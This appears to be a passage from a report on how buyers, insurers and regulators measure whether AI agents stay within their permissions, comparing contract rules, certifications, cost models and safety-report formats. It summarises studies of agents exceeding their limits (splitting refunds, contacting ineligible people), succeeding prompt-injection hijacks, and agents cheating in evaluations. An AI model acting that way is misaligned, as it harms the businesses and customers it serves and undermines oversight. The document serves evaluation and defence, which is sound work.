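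For a time GSA seemed likely to extend the Pentagon's demand to ordinary purchases. Its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out shortly after the breakup. It included a license for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft backed away from that license. It also dropped a term that would have stopped a system from refusing work because of its supplier's own policies, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. The final clause overrides supplier policies that conflict with it, but without those two terms a supplier's limit on use is less likely to conflict with it.

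Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order and the Pentagon's designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation made under a different law. By late September Anthropic had joined its competitors in signing the White House Accord. This suggests that relations have improved, but the Accord doesn't specify whether agencies may buy Claude or on what terms.

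The dispute was about which jobs a customer may give a model, while action safety is about whether the agent stays within the job it has. A supplier could accept every lawful use and still sell an agent that splits refunds to get around a limit. Strict terms of use don't guarantee careful agents either, as the UK institute's test showed when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The permit office should read a supplier's use policy to find out whether the office may use the model, but it needs other evidence of how the agent behaves.

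### What European buyers can demand

The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on model developers, so private firms benefit as well as public buyers. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build AI systems on them. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, input and output formats, and training data, but not test results.

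The Act does require enough information for those companies to understand a model's "capabilities and limitations". The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, adds a standard form for this information. Developers that sign the Code's transparency chapter promise to answer requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. A shop that builds its own refund agent could use this promise to request hijacking results, though the developer might reply with a general description instead of a rate. A shop that subscribes to a finished product would have to rely on its seller to ask. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the Act's documentation duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

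Developers of models with systemic risk face much stricter testing requirements. They must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, and document the results for the European Commission's AI Office. The Code's safety chapter covers loss of control over AI, hacking and other large-scale dangers, so the tests concern much larger harms than a series of bad refunds. Much of the evidence from these tests stays with the regulator, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break their duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

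The Act comes closest to requiring a behavioral metric in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to decide on public benefits. Suppliers will have to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, and protect the system against attempts at manipulation. For an agent, a supplier could define accuracy to include staying within its permissions, though the Act doesn't specify this. In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An agent that handles ordinary refunds would probably not count as high-risk even then.

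Public buyers can already choose to add model contractual clauses for AI to their contracts. A network of public purchasers supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version requires technical documentation, logging and human oversight, and leaves the parties to fill in the levels of accuracy and robustness. A city could enter a maximum rate of unauthorized refunds there and specify the test that measures it. It would have to put the penalty for exceeding that rate in the main contract, because the clauses leave payment and liability to the parties.

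### The rules side by side

| Rule | Buyer | Document required | Behavioral metric | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-22 | US federal agencies | Vendor's testing procedures, with more for high-impact uses | None set; the agency chooses what to test | Whatever performance terms the agency adds |
| OMB memo M-26-04 | US federal agencies | Use policy, card, user guides, feedback channel | Optional scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
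| GSA's AI clause | US agencies buying under GSA contracts | Summary of recorded agent actions; notice of weakened guardrails | None set; the government may run its own tests | Suspension at any time |
| State contracts | State agencies | Varies | No common metric | Varies |
| White House Accord | None: voluntary promises by six companies | None for buyers | None announced; standards for internal controls due January 31, 2027 | None for purchases |
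| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies building on a model | Technical description of the model | None for buyers | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Organizations using such systems | Instructions for use | Accuracy, with the supplier's chosen metrics | Fines, once the postponed duties apply |
| EU model contractual clauses | Public buyers that adopt them | Technical documentation and instructions | Levels that the parties fill in | Set in the main contract |

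## How companies review model vendors, with a worked purchase

Private companies can't use GSA's clause, but before signing they can ask a vendor to fill in a questionnaire, show a certificate or carry insurance. Most of these checks cover the vendor's precautions, and few show how often its agents take unauthorized actions. A buyer who wants to know that usually has to run a trial and decide how much to rely on the result.

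### Questionnaires, management standards and analysts' lists

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), a form on which organizations assess their own AI controls in areas such as governance, security and privacy. It extends an older cloud-security form, which the alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4* (2024) describes as a set of yes/no questions. The alliance also publishes a framework of AI controls, and the latest version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with audit materials, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

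A "no" on such a form can be enough to end a review, for example if the vendor keeps no record of tool calls, but a "yes" is less informative. Suppose one vendor's agent breaks its refund limit once in 1,000 tasks and another's once in 20. If the form asks whether the vendor restricts what its agents can do, both can truthfully answer yes.

Some vendors also hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which IEC (2023) describes as a set of requirements for establishing, running and improving an AI management system. ISO adds that the standard suits any organization that develops, provides or uses AI products. An auditor therefore checks how a company manages its AI risks. The certificate does not score how an agent behaves, and a company with excellent procedures can still sell an agent that often splits refunds.

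Analysts' lists have a similar gap. In early 2024, Forrester compared ten model providers on 21 criteria (Forrester, 2024). It measured capability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a coding test. It also assessed the vendor's strategy, governance and security tools, and speed under heavy use. Forrester's announcement mentions no measure of agents' actions, which is unsurprising because few companies ran agents then.

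Gartner's *How to Evaluate LLMs Amid Disruptions Like DeepSeek* sorts the criteria into model type, performance and cost. It puts safety under performance and describes it as finding and reducing risks "in outputs", which may not cover tool calls. Its list of costs is more helpful because it includes governance, security and compliance as well as the API price. If a cheap model needs twice as much supervision, the extra supervision is part of the cost of using it.

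### A certificate for agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to measuring actions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched this standard in 2025. It applies to a particular agent with its tools and permissions. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the requirements. Three of them concern actions directly:

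- B006 calls for safeguards that keep agents within their intended scope and privileges.
- D003 calls for restrictions on tool calls, such as lists of approved tools, rate limits and caps on transactions.
- D004 calls for outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months, including whether the agent takes unauthorized actions.

AIUC uses an unauthorized refund as its example. The vendor would show its tool settings, transaction limits and records of tool calls, and a tester would try to get the agent to exceed its authority. A shop buying a finished refund agent would learn from this certificate that someone had tested the agent for unauthorized refunds, the failure the shop most wants to avoid.

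The shop would not learn how often the agent failed. D004 sets out how often to test and what to record, but it does not set a maximum failure rate for passing. In the refund example, the report records the acceptance criteria and findings, and the buyer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To compare two certified agents, the shop would need both test reports, and the tests would have to be similar.

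Under the standard, a cap on transactions is also an expected control, but human approval of sensitive operations is optional. A shop that relies on a supervisor's approval should check that the audit covered it.

AIUC-1 is less useful to a team choosing a model to use through an API. Its requirement on checking model providers covers data handling, personal data, security and compliance, but not how the model behaves with tools. AIUC argues, correctly, that assessing the model alone can't show whether a company has its own agent under control, but the team has to pick a model before it has an agent to certify.

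In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, finds problems with the standard's independence. The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before 2008, which collected fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would lose money if it insured bad agents. That incentive should grow as AIUC's insurance business grows, but it is weak when a certified vendor doesn't buy insurance from AIUC. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assessors could create false confidence.

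Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest results. The model version matters most because a vendor can replace the model between annual audits.

### What insurers require

Insurers have a direct reason to measure harm, since they pay for it. For years, ordinary business policies covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. But in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). One of them, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury and damage arising out of generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission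 to use the exclusions.

The change probably makes little difference to ordinary refund mistakes. General liability insurance covers claims that other people make against the shop, and an overpaid refund is the shop's own loss. A shop whose agent published a customer's private details would have more reason to check its policy.

Specialist policies are filling part of the gap. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, from Insurance Thought Leadership, describes a Munich Re product that pays when a model's accuracy falls below agreed thresholds. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the two insurers began offering AI vendors cover of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars against defined performance failures. Armilla covers mistakes by agents, including wrong decisions and failures to escalate,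 with limits of up to $25 million per customer and $5 million per model.

Insurance that pays out past a set threshold could help with action safety because the insurer and the policyholder have to agree on a measurement. If a policy paid out when unauthorized refunds exceeded 0.5% of tasks, someone would have to define an unauthorized refund and count how many occurred. Insurers also inspect systems before covering them. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and AIUC certifies systems before it insures them. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe each system is.

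Armilla's *Covering AI* reports that customers now require AI insurance from their vendors, a trend that Armilla profits from. Proof of insurance shows that an insurer accepted the risk at some price. Quotes for the same agent running on two models would be more useful, because buyers could use the difference in premiums to estimate the difference in expected losses.

Such quotes may be rough for some time. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an actuary's article, Li points to sparse records of what agents did and to behavior that varies from one run to the next. Lyons adds that there is little history of losses, and that an AI can repeat one error across thousands of cases before anyone notices.

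### Three ways to weigh safety against price

Suppose the shop wants a second agent to settle disputed deliveries. For each claim, the agent reads a long exchange of emails, checks the courier's records and decides whether to pay. It handles 100 claims a day. The shop has two models to choose from, with these invented figures:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 90 | 85 |
| Price score (higher is cheaper) | 40 | 90 |
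| Speed score | 50 | 85 |
| Safety score | 95 | 60 |
| Cost per claim | $2.50 | $0.80 |
| Claims with a harmful action | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The simplest rule is to exclude any model below a minimum safety score. If the shop sets the minimum at 70, it can't buy B, however low its price. If it sets the minimum at 50, both models qualify, and B probably wins on price and speed.

A threshold stops a vendor from making up for poor safety with a discount. But it ignores differences among the models that pass, and the shop has to decide what evidence shows that a model passes. If the shop will accept at most 0.2% harmful actions, then by the rule of three, a model that handled 1,500 claims without a failure would qualify. Model A's true rate is half that limit, yet it would pass this test only 22% of the time. A fairer test would use more claims and allow a few failures.

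A weighted score lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The shop multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

| Weights for capability, price, speed and safety | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 25%, 15%, 20% | 72.5 | 81.25 |
| 30%, 15%, 10%, 45% | 80.75 | 74.5 |

A overtakes B once safety's weight exceeds 36%, if the other three weights keep the proportions they have in the first row. A manager who already prefers one model can therefore make it win by adjusting the weights, so the shop should set them before it sees the scores.

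The scoring scale matters as much as the weights. The shop could instead score safety as the percentage of claims without a harmful action, giving A 99.9 and B 99.5. B would then win 92.3 to 83.0, even with a 45% weight on safety, because a fivefold difference in the share of claims with a harmful action becomes a gap of only 0.4 points.

Expected cost avoids both problems by putting harm in dollars:

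expected cost per claim = price + (rate of harmful actions × average loss)

Model A costs $1.70 more per claim and prevents four harmful actions per 1,000 claims. The two models cost the same when the average loss is

($2.50 − $0.80) / (0.005 − 0.001) = $425.

A is worth its price if the average loss per harmful action is above $425. If each harmful action loses the $480 price of a coffee machine, a claim costs $2.98 with A and $3.20 with B. But a supervisor might have approved half of those payments anyway, in which case the average loss is $240 and B is cheaper, at $2.00 against $2.74. The shop therefore needs to know how much it loses on the average unauthorized payment as well as how many there are.

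The break-even point also depends on the price gap. In the earlier comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the cheaper model saved only 0.7 cents per refund. With that gap and the same difference in harm, the safer model would pay for itself once the average loss exceeded $1.75.

### Other costs, and losses that an average hides

A cautious model may drop permitted claims, a slow one keeps customers waiting, and a risky one needs more checking. The shop can add the costs of all three to the model's price. In this invented example, an employee takes five minutes ($2.50) to finish a dropped claim, each minute a customer waits costs 5 cents in lost goodwill, and a human review costs $1. The harm rates include only harm that remains after the reviews.

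| Cost per claim | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the model | $2.50 | $0.80 |
| Dropped claims (10% and 2%) | $0.25 | $0.05 |
| Waiting (4 minutes and 1 minute) | $0.20 | $0.05 |
| Human review (5% and 25% of claims) | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| Total before harm | $3.00 | $1.15 |

The break-even loss rises to about $463 because A's caution and slowness cost the shop more than A saves it on reviews. If A dropped no more claims than B, the break-even loss would fall to about $413, so over-refusal alone can change the decision when typical losses are between those two amounts.

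Rare, very large losses are harder to include. Suppose 999 harmful actions in 1,000 cost $100 each, and in the remaining one the agent sends out the whole customer database, which costs $500,000. The average loss is about $600, so A is the better buy. With B, the shop would have about 180 harmful actions a year and a one-in-six chance that at least one of them sends out the database. In most years, the shop would therefore see an average loss of $100 in its own records and wrongly conclude that B is the better buy.

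The average also treats one loss of $500,000 as no worse than 5,000 losses of $100, although the first could close the shop. The shop would do better to combine two of the rules, setting a minimum threshold for disastrous actions and using expected cost for the rest. Instead of setting a threshold, it could make disastrous actions impossible by denying the agent access to the full database.

An insurer with many customers would see large losses more often than a single shop does. But GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that so many agents depend on so few model developers that losses could hit many customers at once. Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, and they would not be if a new attack hit a popular model.

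### How large a trial has to be

All three rules need a measured failure rate, and small trials can't provide one. If the shop ran 200 claims through B, it would see no harmful action at all 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling 0.1% from 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 2,900 runs per model. The standard formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

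where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. At these prices the runs would cost about $9,600, which is less than two months' difference in price between the models. Judging them could cost more. If an employee spent five minutes on each of the 5,800 runs, the work would take more than 480 hours, so a program should check the tool calls wherever it can.

Even then the answer would be rough. If A failed in about 3 runs and B in about 14 or 15, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates would run from roughly 0.12 to 0.68 percentage points, so the break-even loss could be anywhere from $250 to $1,400.

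The shop can skip most of the runs if it knows where the harm occurs. Suppose every harmful action happens in the 5% of claims that exceed the agent's payment limit. Within that group, A's failure rate is 2% and B's is 10%, and about 140 such claims per model are enough to tell them apart. A trial of only these claims would miss any failure elsewhere, such as a hijacking through a courier's email, so the shop would have to add separate cases for that.

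*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares ways of controlling agents on four measures that would also suit the shop's trial: the share of required actions that agents complete, the share of overreach the controls block, the number of permission requests, and the total time people spend dealing with them.

In the opinion article *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026), a consultant, recommends that buyers agree on a baseline and written success measures before launch, and tie part of the vendor's payment to results. Sweeney is mainly concerned with return on investment, but the shop could add its rate of unauthorized payments to the same contract.

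### Whether permissions matter more than the model

One objection is that the shop would do better to put its effort into instructions, permissions and approval steps than into choosing between models. Voroshilov (2026) makes this case most directly in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*. In a simulated Hong Kong investment firm, an agent had to email quarterly results to clients while a manager kept pressing it to reach more people. The law allowed the agent to contact only people who had agreed to marketing, and in the main test only 14 of 415 contacts met all the firm's conditions.

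When the agent's instructions stated those conditions, it contacted ineligible people in four of 15 runs under the heaviest pressure. (The abstract gives two of 15, apparently from a version with less pressure.) When the instructions stated only a vague purpose, it did so in 13 of 15 runs, and in the worst run it reached 220 people. Four simple controls eliminated these contacts: a stated purpose, limits on the contact search, a log, and a check before each email.

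The gap between four and 13 is too large to be chance, and a sentence of instructions takes almost no effort to add. Voroshilov also concludes that the choice of model mattered far less, but the experiment can't show that because it used one DeepSeek model for all but two shortened runs, which used GPT-4o. It also covers only one invented firm and task, and Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

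*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested different models and agent software by hiding attacks in the files, emails and web pages of simulated workplaces. With the same agent software, OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75.0% against GPT-5.1, with three other models in between. With Sonnet 4.6 in two other agent programs, the rate stayed between 40.0% and 48.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

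One of those programs, NemoClaw, isolates the agent's files and restricts its network connections, yet attacks still succeeded in 45.8% of cases. These restrictions can stop an agent from contacting an unknown server, but they won't necessarily stop it from putting a wrong account number in an email it is allowed to send. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded login details or took a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. The models are old now, but this is the cleanest comparison of the two effects.

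Anthropic commissioned a newer test from the firm Trajectory Labs, with 72 hijacking scenarios and ten attempts at each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the success rates:

| | Without permission checks | With the developer's automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

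The checks stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked on Sol, but Sol with checks was still much easier to hijack than Claude without them. The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic paid for it, each company's models ran in that company's own software, and OpenAI has since updated its checks. However, the testers developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which probably didn't favor Anthropic.

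The studies suggest that limits and instructions affect overreach more than the choice of model does, while the model matters more for hijacking. Voroshilov measured overreach, as did earlier tests. In one, a confirmation policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by four-fifths. In another, Qu and colleagues found a 25-fold difference between two programs running the same model. A clear instruction helps an agent that needs guidance about its task, but an attacker's text competes with that instruction. The pattern has exceptions. Auto mode, for example, cut Mythos 5's high hijacking rate in a browser to zero.

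Confirmation steps also depend on how carefully people review the requests. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic check. Even so, a supervisor who receives 50 refund requests a day could easily become less careful in the same way.

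Reports from ordinary users support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure rather than growing trust.

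Better-designed requests would help, but approving actions one at a time can still fail because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. A supervisor who sees a request for a $96 refund has no reason to refuse it unless the screen also shows the four requests before it.

Software locks keep working however often a model tests them, but the repeated attempts make its runs longer. In one version of Voroshilov's experiment, the agent had a vague purpose and only the log and the final check to restrain it. It tried to email ineligible people two to 12 times per run, and the check refused every attempt. Those runs took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 when all four controls were in place, and two of the longer runs reached no clients. So even when the software blocks every forbidden action,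 an agent that keeps to its limits is cheaper to run.

The shop can include both limits and model choice in the same calculation. Suppose it adds an automatic check that stops 89% of harmful actions, whichever model takes them, and that a stopped action costs nothing. B's rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.055%, below A's rate without the check. If the shop instead relied on people who caught 13.6% of harmful actions, B's rate would fall only to 0.43%.

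With the automatic check on both models, choosing A over B prevents only 0.44 harmful actions per 1,000 claims, and the break-even loss rises from $425 to about $3,900. The 89% catch rate comes from obviously dangerous coding commands, so a check on delivery claims might catch far fewer harmful actions. If it caught close to 89%, the shop should install the check and buy B, unless each harmful action that still got through would cost it thousands of dollars.

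## Proposals for a standard action-safety report

A buyer that compares agents by expected cost needs a failure rate for each, and it usually has to measure those rates itself. If vendors published them in a common format, the buyer could rule out most candidates before running a trial.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to fill in one template for 30 agent products, such as ChatGPT Agent and Salesforce's Agentforce. They used public information up to the end of 2025 and gave the developers four weeks to send corrections. Fewer than a quarter of the developers replied, and they made substantive comments on only four products.

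Eight of the template's 45 fields concern safety. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists them: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) and known incidents. Across the 30 products that makes 240 entries, of which 135 were empty:

| Type of product | Products | Safety entries | Empty |
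|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 104 | 69 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 96 | 42 (44%) |

The developers of 25 products disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23 products. Only Claude Code had an entry in all eight fields. Staufer and colleagues list four products as having their own system cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), although they count only two in one of their case studies.

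An empty entry in the Index means the researchers found nothing public, so the developer may have run tests and kept the results private. A product with every entry filled in isn't necessarily safe, since one of the fields records incidents. The Index is almost a year old, and OpenAI has since published detailed figures on overreach. But those figures describe OpenAI's own models, and most of the empty entries belong to companies that build products on other companies' models.

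### Compliance in place of test results

Enterprise platforms let a company set up agents for work such as sales and customer support. Staufer and colleagues found that the makers of these platforms mostly treat safety as compliance and data security, while the leading model developers publish tests of behavior.

For Breeze, HubSpot points to SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects customers' data, and to compliance with European privacy law and US health-privacy law. It also had a security firm try to break in, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. A shop could learn from this that HubSpot looks after its data, but not how often a Breeze agent would exceed a refund limit.

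The model's system card can't fill that gap, because it doesn't cover HubSpot's tools and instructions or the shop's own approval settings. Breeze asks for approval by default, but agents triggered automatically, for example by a record change, can run without it. Two shops with the same product could therefore have very different failure rates. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* concludes that no single company in the chain from model developer to customer is clearly responsible.

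The platform's maker is best placed to test the combination before a sale, because it knows both the tools and the default settings. It could publish one result with approvals on and another with them off. These results would not cover whatever the shop changed later, but they would describe the safety of the shop's agent much better than a score for the bare model.

### Three designs for a report

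Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, propose the Hazard-Aware System Card. They work at Red Hat, which sells software for running AI. The card is a machine-readable file that the developer's build system would regenerate with each release. It lists the system's parts, its known hazards, the safeguard against each hazard and the problems the developer has fixed. Each hazard gets an ID number, as software vulnerabilities already do.

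Their example is an imaginary health chatbot that gives dangerous advice when users frame questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the hazard the ID ASH-2025-0142, strengthens a filter, and publishes version 1.3 of the card with a note on what changed. The vendor of a refund agent could log "splits payments to stay under a limit" in the same way. The shop's purchasing software could then reject any version with that hazard still open.

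A hazard log is a poor basis for ranking vendors, however, because a vendor that searches hard for problems will have a longer list than one that barely looks. Vendors would also number their own hazards until a central body took over, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede that this could produce overlapping numbers and confusion. They want a probability for each hazard but do not prescribe a common test to measure it.

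*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, and about 75% of them had some safety content. The study identified that content by keywords, so a bare warning that a model "may generate harmful content" could count. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

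Chae and colleagues' Safety Card covers which other models influenced the model, how the developer trained its safeguards, and how easily someone could remove them. It also includes a warning that this information applies only to one exact release, and that anyone who modifies the model has to test it again. These details are useful to a shop that rents an open-weight model from a host or buys a modified copy.

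The card is less useful for judging agents. It has tick-boxes for the tools a model can use, for resistance to some kinds of injected instruction, and for stating that nobody evaluated agentic use. Numerical benchmark results are optional because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more important. That may be right for regulators tracing a flaw through many copies of a model, but the refund shop would learn more from a failure rate for the exact release it plans to use than from that release's origins.

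*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the report that comes closest to what a buyer needs. It would describe the whole agent, what an attacker could do, the test scenarios, the limits the agent had to meet, and the results. It would give 95% confidence intervals and report ordinary tasks separately from stress tests. It would also plot harm against tasks completed, to show whether an agent is safe only because it does little.

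Qi and colleagues also suggest hard limits, such as catastrophic events in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test runs and almost no violations of firm rules. They call these limits a rule of thumb that many teams use, but give no data on how many do. Supporting the 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 runs, even if none ended in catastrophe.

The proposals call for reporting violations both per step and per task. Buyers should insist on the per-task figure, because small per-step rates add up over a task. An agent that breaks a rule in 0.1% of its steps and takes 40 steps per task will break a rule in about 4% of tasks, if the violations are independent.

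| | Hazard-Aware System Card | Safety Card | Survey's report template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Sidhpurwala and colleagues | Chae and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
| Describes | An AI system | An open-weight model | An agent with its tools |
| Main content | Known hazards and fixes | Origins, safety training, known weaknesses | Harm and usefulness in tests |
| Failure rates | A probability for each hazard | Optional | Central, with 95% intervals |
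| After a change | New version of the card | New tests and an updated card | Old failures replayed as tests |

### Work at NIST and MLCommons

Standards bodies have started with guidance on how to run tests. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance for testing language models and agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary and divides them into three stages, which are choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register had already asked for practical advice on measuring the security of agents.

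CAISI found agents cheating in its own evaluations, and NIST now suggests that benchmark designers standardize what an agent may do. If one tester lets an agent search the web for the answer and another forbids it, their scores are not directly comparable.

MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, asked its members to imagine that they had to approve the launch of an agent that could place an order or issue a refund, and to say which evaluations they would want to see (MLCommons, 2025). Representatives of 34 organizations met to discuss the question. Draft principles that MLCommons (2025) published later that year rank agents by maturity. An agent starts at "research grade", meaning it may be able to do the task, and becomes "capable" when it is correct in usual circumstances.

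A ladder is easy for a purchasing department to use, but two agents on the same rung can differ tenfold in how often they overpay. The group's newer agent benchmark measures efficiency. Xu (2026) writes in *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* that it uses real business processes. Workato helped build the benchmark and sells automation software. The benchmark could help with a buyer's figures for speed, but not for harm.

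### The fields a comparison needs

A long template gives vendors more reasons not to fill it in. A shorter one can include a field only if leaving it out could lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. Eleven fields qualify, each because of a problem that has already come up in real tests.

| Field | What the vendor would state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact model; for open weights, also the host and compression | One host's copy can fail where another's works |
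| Scaffold | Agent program and instructions | The same model overreached 25 times as often in one program as in another |
| Permissions | Tools, spending limits and approval steps | A software lock can make a careless model look careful |
| Safeguards | Results with them on and off | A filter may account for the whole difference between two models |
| Threat model | What an attacker can see and change, and when the attacks were written | A result for hijacking may pass for one about overreach |
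| Attempts allowed | Tries per attack goal | A rate for one try looks better than a rate for 15 |
| Trials | Number of runs and of separate scenarios | No failures in 20 runs looks as good as none in 2,000 |
| Interval | 95% interval for each rate | Chance differences look like real ones |
| Severity | Failures counted by size of harm | Many trivial errors can outweigh one disaster |
| Permitted work | Share of allowed tasks completed | An agent that refuses everything wins |
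| Price and latency | Both measured in the same runs as safety | The advertised price may belong to a less safe setting |

Existing reports leave many of these blank. Li and colleagues found that 26 of 45 agent-safety benchmarks and related resources omitted a basic fact such as the number of tasks or tools. Only two of the 40 benchmarks they analyzed in depth explicitly weighted harm by severity. Severity matters particularly at a refund desk, because wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, even though recent models break fewer rules overall.

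The interval needs more care than dividing failures by runs. Testers often run the same scenario several times, and the results tend to come out alike. If each scenario has m runs and the correlation between them is ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a vendor tests 100 scenarios ten times each and finds failures in 3% of runs. Treated as 1,000 independent runs, this gives an interval of 2.1% to 4.3%. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth only about 180, and the interval widens to roughly 1.3% to 6.6%. A vendor should therefore state both the number of runs and the number of scenarios.

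Repeating scenarios is still worthwhile because a single score doesn't show how much an agent's behavior varies between runs. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* finds this gap in current benchmarks.

Price and latency should be measured in the same runs as safety because many models have adjustable reasoning effort. For example, a hypothetical model at high effort makes an unauthorized refund in 1% of runs, costs 12 cents per run and takes 40 seconds. At low effort, the figures are 3%, 4 cents and eight seconds. The vendor could truthfully advertise "1%" on one page and "4 cents" on another, although no effort setting gives a customer both. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, written for health care, similarly lists safety, latency and economic assessment together, and calls for unsafe steps to be reported separately.

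The list leaves out a model's training data, the earlier models it was built from, and company policies. A buyer may need these to judge copyright or privacy risks, but can compare two agents' actions without them.

### One published result in this form

OpenAI's office tests of GPT-6 Astra are among the most useful published results on overreach. Entered in the eleven fields, they look like this:

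| Field | What OpenAI published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Filled |
| Scaffold | Email, messaging, browser, project-management and sales tools | Partly filled |
| Permissions | Complicated on purpose, with a safe way to finish each task | Partly filled |
| Safeguards | Unintended outcomes in 3.4% of cases without the confirmation policy, 3.0% with it | Filled |
| Threat model | No attacker; vague instructions and confusing records | Filled |
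| Attempts allowed | No attacker | Not applicable |
| Trials | Number of runs not stated | **Gap** |
| Interval | Impossible to calculate without the number of runs | **Gap** |
| Severity | Separate rates for transactions, misdirected data and destruction | Partly filled: types, not amounts |
| Permitted work | Not measured in the office results | **Gap** |
| Price and latency | Speed comparison from a different test | **Gap** |

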